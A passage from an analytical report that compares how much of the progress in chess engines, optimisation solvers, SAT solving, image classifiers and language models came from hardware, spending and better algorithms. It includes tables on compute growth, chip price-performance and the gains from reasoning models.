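The opposite swap also favours software. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, a recent version of Stockfish on a 1994 home computer would play as well as Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Engines based on neural networks lost more of their strength on slow hardware, so not all progress in chess software would have been useful in 1994.

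*Komodo 8* (Silver, 2014) describes a match in which a 2014 engine on a smartphone beat a 2006 engine on a desktop computer about 50 times faster, with four wins and two draws. The result suggests that eight years of better software improved play more than a 50-fold increase in speed would have. But six games are very few, and Silver wrote for ChessBase, which sells the winning program. We also can't calculate hardware's share of progress from this match, because the factor of 50 is the gap between a phone and a desktop, not the improvement in computers over eight years.

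### Optimisation software

Airlines, factories and power companies use linear programs to find the cheapest plan that meets a set of constraints. In a mixed-integer program, some of the quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft, which makes the problem much harder. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, measured hardware and software separately. Old code ran about 20 times faster on a modern processor than on a Pentium III. They then compared the fastest old solver for each problem with the fastest new one, running both on the modern processor, and found an average speed-up of about 9-fold for linear programs and 50-fold for mixed-integer ones.

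Algorithms thus have a log share of 42 per cent for linear programs and 57 per cent for mixed-integer ones. Some of that arguably belongs to hardware, because the new solvers could use eight processor cores while the old ones mostly used one, and the benefit of the extra cores counts as better software.

A larger omission, however, makes the 50-fold average understate software progress. The average covers only the 105 mixed-integer problems, out of 339, that both generations of solvers could solve within a day. One standard collection of 240 problems included 149 that no old solver could finish within a day, even on the modern processor. The new solvers typically solved these in under two minutes. Koch and colleagues consider this the most impressive part of the progress, though it cannot be expressed as a speed-up factor.

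Older estimates for mixed-integer solvers are far higher. Hernandez and Brown cite a doubling of speed every 13 months over 21 years on fixed hardware, or nearly 700,000-fold in total. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper, cites speedups of 780,000-fold from software between 1991 and 2015 and about 570,000-fold from hardware between 1993 and 2015. The two contributions are about equal on a logarithmic scale. But the hardware figure implies growth of 83 per cent a year, against 16 per cent in the later study, so it probably describes much larger machines than a desktop computer.

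The measured speed-up can also depend heavily on how researchers chain their comparisons together. Koch and colleagues mention a direct test of the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX, a commercial solver, which found a 68-fold speed-up. Tests of successive versions suggested that speed roughly doubled every year, which would make the total about 65,000-fold. The 1991 version could solve only 15 per cent of the problems within the time limit. For most of the others, the direct test probably recorded the limit as that version's time, which would hide how slow it was.

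More recent progress is harder to divide between hardware and algorithms. In 2020 no leading solver used graphics chips, which are poorly suited to the sparse tables of numbers in these problems. Researchers have since developed methods that suit the chips better, including the linear-program solver *cuPDLPx* (2025). The gain requires both the new chips and the new methods. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the combined speed-up from hardware and algorithms in mixed-integer solvers since the early 2000s at between a thousandfold and a millionfold.

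### Grace's six domains

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) surveyed SAT solvers, game playing, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, optimisation and machine learning. Grace concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as those from hardware, which means algorithms accounted for roughly a third to a half of the total.

The evidence from other fields is very uneven, so this summary is rough. In chess, ratings rose by about 50 points a year over four decades, and hardware seemed to explain about half of that. In factoring, the record rose by 5.5 digits a year, but Grace gave no split between hardware and algorithms because researchers also spent about ten thousand times as much processor time on each record as in 1990. According to one physics source, between 1970 and 1995 algorithms improved simulations of magnetic materials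 by a factor of ten million and hardware by a factor of a thousand. That source was written to argue for funding such simulations and may include only the best examples.

Grace found clear signs of this selection problem in SAT solving. In regular competitions, solvers became 5 to 15 per cent faster a year, while surveys whose problems were chosen afterwards showed much faster progress.

Rating lists can also mix the effects of hardware and software. In 2008 the Swedish Chess Computer Association moved to faster computers and added a much stronger engine at about the same time. The top rating jumped, but the Swedish list alone could not show whether both changes contributed. Other lists that had not changed their hardware showed a smaller jump, so both seem to have contributed.

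### Computing power in five applications

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, report much larger shares for compute. They ran regressions of performance on computing power in five applications:

| Application | Yearly growth in computing power | Effect of ten times as much | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 38% | 242 Elo points | 88% |
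| Go | 95% | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Weather forecasts | 51% | error about ⅓°F smaller | 73–94% |
| Protein structure | 145% | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 70% | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

The regressions contain no measure of algorithms, data or time, so compute's share includes the effects of anything else that improved steadily as computers got faster. The average error in three-day temperature forecasts, for example, fell by 2.8°F between 1972 and 2017. At the growth rate in the table, computing power would account for about 2.7°F of that. But satellites and forecasting methods also improved over that period, and a regression on the number of satellites might have fitted nearly as well.

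Thompson and colleagues defend a causal reading by pointing to experiments in each field. American weather forecasters, for example, test whether a longer calculation gives a better forecast before they ask for a faster computer. These tests show that compute helps, but the published shares do not come from them. Thompson and colleagues also acknowledge that compute's share implicitly includes the contribution of the algorithms needed to use it.

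Two of the results are especially weak. The protein regression has only five systems, because few developers reported their computing power, and the figure for one of them, AlphaFold 1, is a guess based on another program. For oil, Thompson and colleagues first removed the trend over time, since drilling gets harder as the easy sites run out. This also removed any steady improvement in algorithms, so the 85 per cent describes only the remaining variation. That figure comes from a single company, after they excluded three others for thin or implausible data.

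Compute's share of the variation among programs can differ greatly from its share of their improvement over time. In Go, compute explains 49 per cent of the variation among 104 programs, but its growth since 1990 would have added about 71 Elo points a year, or 85 per cent of the long-run average improvement of 84 points. The same calculation for chess gives 90 per cent, far above the 38 per cent log share for hardware in the Stockfish swap. Part of the difference may arise because compute in chess was measured by the number of positions a program examines per second, which faster code can raise without a better computer.

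### The fields side by side

The table combines these results with the main estimates for image classifiers and language models.

| Field and period | Measure | Method | Hardware or compute | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solving, about 1999–2019 (Fichte and colleagues) | Problems solved | Full swap, Shapley value | 45% | 55% |
| Chess, 2013–2021 (*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*) | Compute for equal strength | Old engine on more compute, log share | 38% | 62% |
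| Linear programs, 2001–2020 (Koch and colleagues) | Solving time | Separate tests, log share | 58% | 42% |
| Mixed-integer programs, 2001–2020 (Koch and colleagues) | Solving time | Separate tests, log share | 43% | 57% |
| Six domains, various periods (Grace) | Various | Survey | 50–67% | 33–50% |
| Chess, 1957–2019 (Thompson and colleagues) | Elo rating | Variation explained | 88% | not estimated |
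| Go, from 1990 (Thompson and colleagues) | Elo rating | Variation explained | 49% | not estimated |
| Weather, to 2017 (Thompson and colleagues) | Forecast error | Variation explained | 73–94% | not estimated |
| Protein structure, to about 2021 (Thompson and colleagues) | Match to real structure | Variation explained | 87% | not estimated |
| Oil exploration, BP, from about 1999 (Thompson and colleagues) | Successful wells | Variation explained after removing trend | 85% | not estimated |
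| Image classification, AlexNet to ViT-e | Accuracy | Fitted formula, Shapley value | 44%, plus 15% for data | 42% |
| Language models, 2014–2023 (Ho and colleagues) | Effective compute | Fitted formula, log share | 58% | 42% |

The five rows on variation explained cannot be compared with the others because they measure something different. The unexplained variation in those rows is not an estimate for algorithms, since it includes everything the regression left out. Grace's row overlaps with the fields above it and is too rough for fine comparisons. The SAT row is based on the number of problems solved, so its closeness to the solver rows may be partly a coincidence. The chess swap, the two solver rows and the language row all use log shares and are the most alike, but "hardware" in the first three means one faster computer, while "compute" in the language row also includes buying many more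 chips.

### Why the shares differ

Some of the difference in shares comes from limits on what the tests can measure. If researchers record the time limit as the solving time for every problem a solver fails to finish, a short limit hides most of the old solvers' weakness. Koch and colleagues show that the measured speed-up for mixed-integer programs would be 37-fold with a one-hour limit and 335-fold with a 24-hour limit, which would raise the log share for algorithms from 55 to 66 per cent. Other scoring rules in common use could raise it to 75 per cent. In the SAT swap, the new solvers on the new computer solved 191 of the 200 problems, so harder problems would probably have shown an even larger combined gain from hardware and software. Faulty labels similarly limit scores for image classification.

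Algorithmic gains also tend to be larger on harder problems. Between 1997 and 2002, CPLEX became about 12 times faster on mixed-integer programs overall, but 528 times faster on those that had taken the old version more than 27 hours. Grace found a milder pattern in SAT competitions, where solving times fell by 9 per cent a year for problems that had taken less than a second and by 24 per cent for those that had taken more than 100 seconds. Luck probably exaggerates both patterns. Reordering a problem's constraints can change a solver's running time enormously, so some problems look hard only because the old solver happened to be slow on them, and the gains on these will look larger than they are. Still, the transformer's advantage similarly grows with scale, and the pattern means that a study of harder tasks will attribute a larger share of progress to algorithms.

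A field's maturity affects how fast it progresses more than it affects how that progress divides between hardware and algorithms. Before 2001, linear programming algorithms and the machines running them each became about a thousand times faster in little more than a decade. Over the next two decades the theory advanced little, and algorithms became only nine times faster. But the processors in these tests became only 20 times faster, so algorithms' share of the total speedup, on a log scale, fell only from about 50 to 42 per cent.

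Data matters only in some fields. A SAT solver or a traditional chess engine doesn't learn from examples, so a shortage of them can't limit what it gains from more computing power. In image classification, larger datasets account for some of the progress, which reduces the shares of both compute and algorithms. Weather forecasts also depend on observations, but the regression leaves them out. None of these studies tests whether a shortage of data raises or lowers compute's share relative to that of algorithms.

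When researchers count results instead of speed, the shares depend on how much performance improves with more compute. Only 14 of the optimisation problems took the old solvers between two and 24 hours, so a computer 12 times faster would have brought few more problems within a two-hour limit. New algorithms made 149 problems in one collection solvable within a day. Algorithms would account for nearly all the progress measured in problems solved, compared with 57 per cent measured in solving time. Chess engines likewise gain fewer rating points from each doubling of speed as they get stronger, so a comparison between recent engines will attribute a larger share of progress to software than one between early engines. Log shares avoid this problem unless the gains from algorithms depend on scale.

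The shares differ mainly because compute grew at different rates. In the mixed-integer study, hardware became about 16 per cent faster each year and algorithms about 22 per cent faster. In Ho and colleagues' study of language models, compute grew about 4.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. Algorithms therefore improved much faster in language models, yet they accounted for a smaller share of progress there, 42 per cent compared with 57 per cent in the mixed-integer study. If computing power for optimisation had grown 4.6-fold a year, the algorithmic share would have been 11 per cent. For language models, the share would have been 88 per cent if compute had grown by only 16 per cent a year, assuming that researchers had still found the same improvements and that these had been worth as much at smaller scale.

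Rapid growth in compute also lowered algorithms' share in the later pairs of image classifiers. Faster chips produced only part of that growth. AI developers also bought many more chips and ran them for longer, whereas the solver and chess comparisons use a single machine throughout.

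## Dividing progress among spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of fourfold to sixfold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026. The performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown more slowly, by a factor of about 1.5 a year since 2023. Most of the growth in compute therefore came from developers spending more. A two-way split between compute and algorithms hides this because it counts higher spending and better chips together as compute.

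### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

To find a run's compute, multiply the number of chips by the length of the run, the chips' top speed and their utilisation, which is the fraction of that speed they reach in practice. Epoch AI estimated how quickly the first three grew among the largest models since 2018:

| Cause | Yearly growth | Log share of the growth in compute |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69-fold | 41% |
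| Longer runs | 1.53-fold | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | 27% |

The three rates multiply to 3.6-fold a year, slightly less than the 4.2-fold annual growth in compute over the same period, because developers disclose different details for different models. Epoch AI left out utilisation, which rose about 1.1-fold a year, because only 22 models had figures for it.

These shares are based on chips and hours, and they differ when calculated in dollars because faster chips cost more. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, has roughly 200 times the performance of its P100 from 2016, at about 5.5 times the price after adjusting for inflation. On a log scale, the higher price offsets about a third of the gain in speed. Performance per dollar rose 37-fold, or about 49 per cent a year over nine years.

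### The split in dollars

Researchers who want to separate money from chips can write the growth of effective compute as

growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance × growth in algorithmic efficiency × corrections

Price-performance is the computing performance a dollar buys. The corrections account for changes in utilisation and arithmetic precision, and for costs other than chips. Like Solow's growth accounting, the formula is true by definition, and the only difficulty is measuring its terms.

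Whether longer training runs count as spending depends on how spending is defined. Epoch AI charges each run for the share of the hardware's working life it uses, so a run that lasts twice as long costs twice as much. If spending instead meant the purchase price of the whole cluster of chips, run length would have to be counted as a separate factor.

Two models from Epoch AI's list of training costs illustrate the formula without the algorithmic term. Training GPT-3 (2020) took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $2 million in 2023 dollars. Training Grok 4 (2025) took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cost about $500 million. Compute grew 1,600-fold and spending 250-fold, so a dollar bought about 6.5 times as many operations. On a log scale, spending accounts for 75 per cent of the growth in compute, or 70 to 80 per cent allowing for rounding in the two costs.

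### Shares at current rates

The newest price-performance series, from Epoch AI, covers the chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. It shows performance per constant dollar growing by 49 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66 per cent. The next table combines that rate with fivefold growth in compute and the threefold yearly gain from algorithms that Ho and colleagues estimated for pre-training. The spending row shows the growth in compute that remains after accounting for cheaper chips.

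| Source of growth | Yearly growth | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| Spending and other causes | 3.4-fold | 45% |
| Cheaper computing | 1.49-fold | 15% |
| Better algorithms | 3-fold | 41% |
| Effective compute | 15-fold | 100% |

With the slightly older figure of 1.4-fold for price-performance, cheaper computing would have 12 per cent and spending 47 per cent.

Epoch AI's dashboard also directly estimates that spending on training grows 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold annual growth in compute per dollar gives 5.2-fold growth in compute, close to the measured fivefold. An older series puts spending growth at only 2.4-fold, but it starts in 2016 and mixes language models with systems for images, games and biology. If that figure were right for recent language models, spending's share would fall to 32 per cent, and the corrections would have to account for another 12 per cent.

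Lower precision is probably the largest correction. Epoch AI's price-performance series multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip gets the same score whether it does one 16-bit operation or two 8-bit ones. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can get up to twice as many operations from the same chip, and the 49 per cent includes none of that gain. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) projects that 8-bit training could be standard by about 2028. A doubling spread over four years would add 19 per cent a year to the count of operations, or about 6 per cent of the growth in effective compute. Some of the credit belongs to researchers, who have to find ways to keep training stable with less exact numbers.

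Utilisation may now be falling. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15 to 35 per cent of their top speed in pre-training but only 5 to 20 per cent in reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of its time generating answers. At the midpoints of these ranges, a developer that moved half of its chip time from pre-training to reinforcement learning would lower its average utilisation by a quarter.

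The fivefold growth in compute is a trend fitted to the years since 2020. Epoch AI has little data on closed frontier models after early 2025, so the rate for 2026 could be quite different.

### How fast algorithms improve

The threefold rate for algorithms leaves out post-training. In Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026, Anson Ho gave a broader estimate that includes post-training and better data. His best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of twofold to 50-fold. Keeping the other rates the same, the shares become:

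| Yearly gain from algorithms | Algorithms | Cheaper computing | Spending and other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 30% | 17% | 53% |
| 3-fold | 41% | 15% | 45% |
| 10-fold | 59% | 10% | 31% |
| 50-fold | 71% | 7% | 22% |

Algorithms account for most of the progress whenever they improve faster than compute grows, which here means more than fivefold a year. Ho's interval for algorithmic improvement extends well above and below that rate. Uncertainty about compute growth affects the split much less. If algorithms improve threefold a year, their share is 44 per cent when compute grows fourfold and 38 per cent when it grows sixfold. Any claim that either compute or algorithms contributed most of the recent progress therefore depends on the rate of algorithmic improvement, which nobody has measured well. The small share for cheaper computing is more secure, since it is below a fifth in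 every row.

Ho's figure of tenfold a year is a judgement based on several weak estimates, and he writes that it could change from one day to the next. He also finds it hard to reconcile with the designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which are not very different. The models came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make the later one's methods about a million times more efficient. He attributes much of the gain to better data and to algorithms that help more at larger scale. Post-training could account for some of the difference between threefold and tenfold, but the only yearly figure Ho cites for it is an informal one from Anthropic, also threefold, given without reasoning.

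Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a well-known estimate of this split in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He measured progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and estimated that compute and algorithmic efficiency were each adding about half an order of magnitude a year. He separately considered a third source, "unhobbling", which covers changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as training it to follow instructions, letting it reason step by step or giving it tools.

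Compute has since grown at about the pace Aschenbrenner expected, or a little faster. The compute used in the largest known training run grew 24-fold between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Grok 4 in July 2025, or 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, and Epoch AI's trend since 2020 is 0.7. His figure for algorithms is harder to check. Ho's best guess is one order of magnitude a year, twice Aschenbrenner's 0.5, but it includes post-training, which Aschenbrenner mostly counted separately as "unhobbling". Ho's interval, from 0.3 to 1.7 orders of magnitude a year, includes Aschenbrenner's figure.

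### Investors, chipmakers and researchers

The spending term depends on investors and lenders, because AI companies have been buying more compute than their revenue could pay for. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year. These totals include serving customers and research experiments as well as training.

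So far, the money has been available. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that funds data centres and chips for Anthropic, under a plan the company announced when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. Larger companies give lenders some protection on most of the debt. Broadcom, which helps supply the chips, agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of it if Anthropic stops paying. Most of that protected debt pays 5.75 per cent interest, while lenders wanted 8.5 per cent on a $4.5 billion portion that lacks this protection and is repaid last.

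Revenue has also risen quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. But Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists a June 2026 projection that capital spending by five large cloud companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Beyond that point, the companies have to fund further growth in spending from borrowing, savings or new investors.

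Price-performance depends on chipmakers and improves in jumps. It rose only 6 per cent a year from 2023 to the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It also depends on profit margins. Google's TPU v6e offers about two and a half times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300, partly because Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's large margin. If Nvidia cut its prices, price-performance would rise even if its chips did not improve.

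Shortages have the opposite effect. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that hourly rents rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026. A developer whose rent for the same performance rose by 30 per cent would lose most of a 49 per cent yearly gain from better chips. The price-performance series doesn't include this rise in rents because it ends in 2025 and uses purchase prices.

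The algorithmic term depends on spending as well as researchers. Epoch AI's newsletter notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. The resulting gains count as algorithmic progress in the formula, although they too would shrink if investors withdrew.

### Slower growth in spending

The two-way split cannot show what would happen if budgets stopped growing, because compute would still increase as chips got cheaper. The next table applies the three-way split to several cases, assuming algorithms keep improving at the same rate.

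| Case | Growth in compute | Effective compute, algorithms 3-fold | Effective compute, algorithms 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current trends continue | 5-fold | 15-fold | 50-fold |
| Runs stop getting longer | 3.6-fold | 11-fold | 36-fold |
| Compute grows only as fast as chip sales | 2.5-fold | 7.5-fold | 25-fold |
| Spending per run stays flat | 1.5-fold | 4.5-fold | 15-fold |
| Spending and price-performance both stay flat | none | 3-fold | 10-fold |

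With flat spending, effective compute would gain orders of magnitude at 55 per cent of its current rate if algorithms improve threefold a year, and at 69 per cent if they improve tenfold a year.

Runs may stop getting longer quite soon. Epoch AI finds that frontier language models' training time has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. Suppose a run has to finish by a certain date. A developer who starts T years earlier gets T years of calculation, but has to use older chips and algorithms. If these improve together at a rate g, effective compute is proportional to

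T·e^(−gT)

which is highest when T = 1/g. With chips improving 1.35-fold a year and algorithms threefold, as Epoch AI assumes, the best length is 8.6 months, and the current trend would reach it around May 2027. At Ho's tenfold rate for algorithms, it would be only 4.6 months. Developers could make up for shorter runs by using more chips at once, but that would require larger clusters and so more money up front.

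The third case in the table, with compute growing 2.5-fold a year, describes what happens when the leading developers can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips. Anthropic and OpenAI probably used 15 to 20 per cent of all working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute grows fourfold a year while the world total grows threefold, they will use about 80 per cent within five years. After that, their growth would have to match the industry's. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, the rate that annual growth of 70 per cent in spending and 49 per cent in price-performance would produce.

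To keep compute growing fourfold a year from then on, the industry would have to increase its capital spending about 2.7-fold every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, annual spending would pass $7 trillion in 2029, around 7 per cent of the world's current output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy. Otherwise, it still expects progress to continue, because even constant spending on chips would add to the total stock for years.

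The cases with slower growth in compute probably overestimate algorithmic progress. Researchers need compute for experiments, so tighter budgets could slow the search for better methods. Scale-dependent algorithms also save more compute as training runs grow. If a developer's runs stopped growing, it would keep the savings it already had, but they would stop increasing, and methods that needed still larger runs might never become useful.

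## Reasoning models and the sources of progress since 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of steps before it answers. Until then, the main way to improve a model with more compute was a larger pre-training run. Reasoning models gave developers two more ways to use compute, and neither is easy to classify as training compute or algorithms.

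### Four sources of progress

Developers use compute first to pre-train a model to predict text, and then to train it further with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions or code with tests, and training makes it more likely to use the approaches that led to right answers. Much of the compute for this stage goes into generating the attempts.

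Inference compute grows with the number of tokens the finished model writes for each answer. Users can often adjust it. The developer documentation for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, lists five levels of reasoning effort for the same trained model. The remaining source of progress is new methods and data, such as better designs and new practice problems.

Reasoning training belongs in more than one of these categories. Researchers had to discover how to teach a language model to use long chains of thought well, which is an algorithmic advance. But the discovery matters largely because it made more spending on reinforcement learning and inference worthwhile. Similarly, much of the transformer's value appeared only when developers added compute. Noam Brown (2026) of OpenAI, in his lecture *RL for LLMs*, presents reasoning models as a new dimension for scaling.

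### A tenfold gain from reasoning

*Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Anson Ho and Arden Berg (Epoch AI, August 2025), estimates the compute-equivalent gain of o1 over GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. The estimate uses an S-shaped curve fitted to the pre-training compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the gain was about 9, meaning that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much pre-training compute to match o1's score.

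Other benchmarks and pairs of models gave gains of between 1 and 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10. A tenfold gain would take about two years at the threefold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimated for pre-training. The reasoning models probably needed less than 20 per cent more training compute than the models they were built on.

The estimate could be too low, because later GPT models also had better pre-training methods and the curve counts those improvements as gains from compute. It could also overstate how much training improved, because o1 writes much longer answers and the calculation leaves out the extra compute they require. The pairs are also partly guesswork. For instance, Ho and Berg had to assume that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added.

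The gain also varies by task. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined, but it raised scores by more than five percentage points on most of the rest. It helped greatly with competition maths but hardly at all with creative writing or guessing where a photograph was taken. Benchmarks tend to have answers that are easy to check, so they probably overstate how much reasoning helps with ordinary work.

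### Better training or longer answers

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, which lets researchers separate some of the effects of training from those of longer answers. Ho and Berg compared the gains in the two modes and attributed roughly half of the total gain, on a logarithmic scale, to training and half to longer answers. But even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older model, so the half attributed to training is partly due to extra inference compute.

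In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Toby Ord corrected for this using the same data. He plotted the newer model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote and extended the trend line back to the length of the older model's answers. The gap between the line and the older model's score at that length is the gain from training alone, and the rest of the improvement comes from writing more tokens.

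| Benchmark | Gain at the same answer length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The straight line is least reliable for the last benchmark, a maths competition on which the older model scored close to zero. Ord found that with an S-shaped curve, longer answers still accounted for most of the improvement. But the evidence comes from one pair of models, and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet may not have been the true starting point.

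The MATH Level 5 result shows how much the split between compute and algorithms depends on the treatment of inference compute. Training compute barely changed between the two models, so the table treats it as constant:

| Treatment of longer answers | Gain to explain | Compute | Methods and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as compute | 34 points | 82% | 18% |
| Count them as part of the algorithm | 34 points | about 0% | about 100% |
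| Hold answers at the older model's length | 6 points | about 0% | about 100% |

Researchers who record only training compute use the second treatment by default. It is suited to measuring what a developer can achieve with a given training run. The first is more useful to someone paying for the answers, because the newer model needed up to 30 times as many tokens for the full gain. The third isolates improvement at a fixed number of tokens per answer, but its result depends on the number chosen. If both models had to write 30 times as much, the older one might gain very little, and nearly all of the 34 points would count as coming from better methods.

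For the same reason, the 82 per cent depends on the order of counting. Ord adds the training first and the longer answers second. If the older model would have gained nothing from extra tokens, longer answers contribute nothing when counted first, and their Shapley value is 41 per cent. The true figure is probably higher, since even older models can benefit from extra inference compute, for instance by answering a question many times and choosing the most common answer. But much of the gain comes from the interaction between the training and the longer answers, much as the transformer's gain came from an interaction, and calling it "mostly inference" credits that interaction to compute.

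### Returns to reinforcement learning

Developers can also use more compute for reinforcement learning itself. When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of the model's scores on AIME, a maths competition for American school students. One plotted the scores against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute used to answer questions (inference). In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compared their slopes. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent.

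At that rate, a gain that takes 100 times as much inference compute would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later OpenAI chart fits the pattern. Scores on another version of the test rose from about 26 to 88 per cent across o1 and its successor, o3, as reinforcement-learning compute increased 10,000 times. OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and o3 could match o1's scores with about a third as many tokens.

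Ord also estimates that reinforcement learning compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute, which was roughly the step between successive GPT generations up to GPT-4. He bases this on the o1 slopes and two earlier studies, which suggest that 100 times as much training compute improves performance about as much as 1,000 times as much inference compute. The millionfold figure is only a rough guess, because the estimate involves many steps and the two earlier studies were not about reasoning models.

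Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely through longer outputs but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. That figure rests on a few points read from charts, and how quickly scores rise with compute depends on the algorithm. In one published comparison, at much smaller scale, scores rose more than twice as fast with compute under one reinforcement-learning method as under another. OpenAI also had little reason to use its reinforcement-learning compute efficiently in 2024, when it was a small part of the total. A better algorithm could therefore make reinforcement learning scale much better than it did for o1, but outsiders have no recent scaling curves from the leading companies to check whether this has happened.

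### Why GPT-5 needed less training compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was the last large test of the older approach of scaling up pre-training. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, an essay on the newsletter tmychow, compares the model with a trend fitted to eight of Meta's Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. GPT-4.5 scored at least as well as the trend predicted for a model with about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. Scaling therefore still worked, but it was no longer the cheapest way to improve a model. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believed OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic (*Where have the really big AI models gone?*).

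Epoch AI uses round numbers to explain how GPT-5 could outperform GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, with less training compute. Before reasoning models, developers typically spent about 100 times as much on pre-training as on later training, say $200 million and $2 million. With the new reasoning techniques, a model with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of later training could perform as well as the earlier model.

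OpenAI could in principle have applied those techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the practice problems and the compute for experiments, and faced strong competition from Anthropic. If so, OpenAI chose the smaller run partly because it was short of time, and the choice does not show that a larger run would have been useless.

On the original scale of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, GPT-5 is 0.56 units ahead of GPT-4.5, about a year of progress at the frontier. If k is 0.168, the effect of compute estimated from Llama models, closing that gap with training compute alone would take a 28-fold increase. If reasoning accounted for a tenfold gain, other improvements would have to supply a factor of nearly three, plus enough to make up for GPT-5's smaller training run. These gains count as better methods only if GPT-5's longer answers are treated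 as part of the method.

GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, based on press reports of the company's projections.

### The faster rise of the ECI

Capabilities began to improve faster at about the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models using ECI scores from 1 September 2026. The best non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, gained about 6 points a year. The best reasoning models gained 14 points a year, and their line starts about 5 points above the non-reasoning line. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, which did not separate the two kinds of model, found that the rate of improvement rose from about 8 to 15 points a year.

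Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration on three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and a combined maths index. It tested eight kinds of curve by how well they predicted later results, and on these three measures separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best. Reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. The fourth measure, WeirdML, which is based on unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration.

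Faster growth in training compute can't explain the acceleration. At the same k of 0.168, each doubling of training compute adds about 2.8 ECI points, so fivefold yearly growth would add 6.4 points a year. That is less than half of the newer slope, and many of the best models of 2025 fell well short of fivefold growth. Most of the acceleration must have come from a mix of reinforcement learning, longer answers, and better methods and data.

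The trend is much less useful for dividing the credit among those causes. Epoch AI notes that developers began using more inference compute, more reinforcement learning and explicit reasoning all within a few months. The ECI also includes scores from models that think at length, so it reflects the benefit of inference compute but not how much they used. Epoch AI classifies every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so the steeper line also includes any other improvement made since then.

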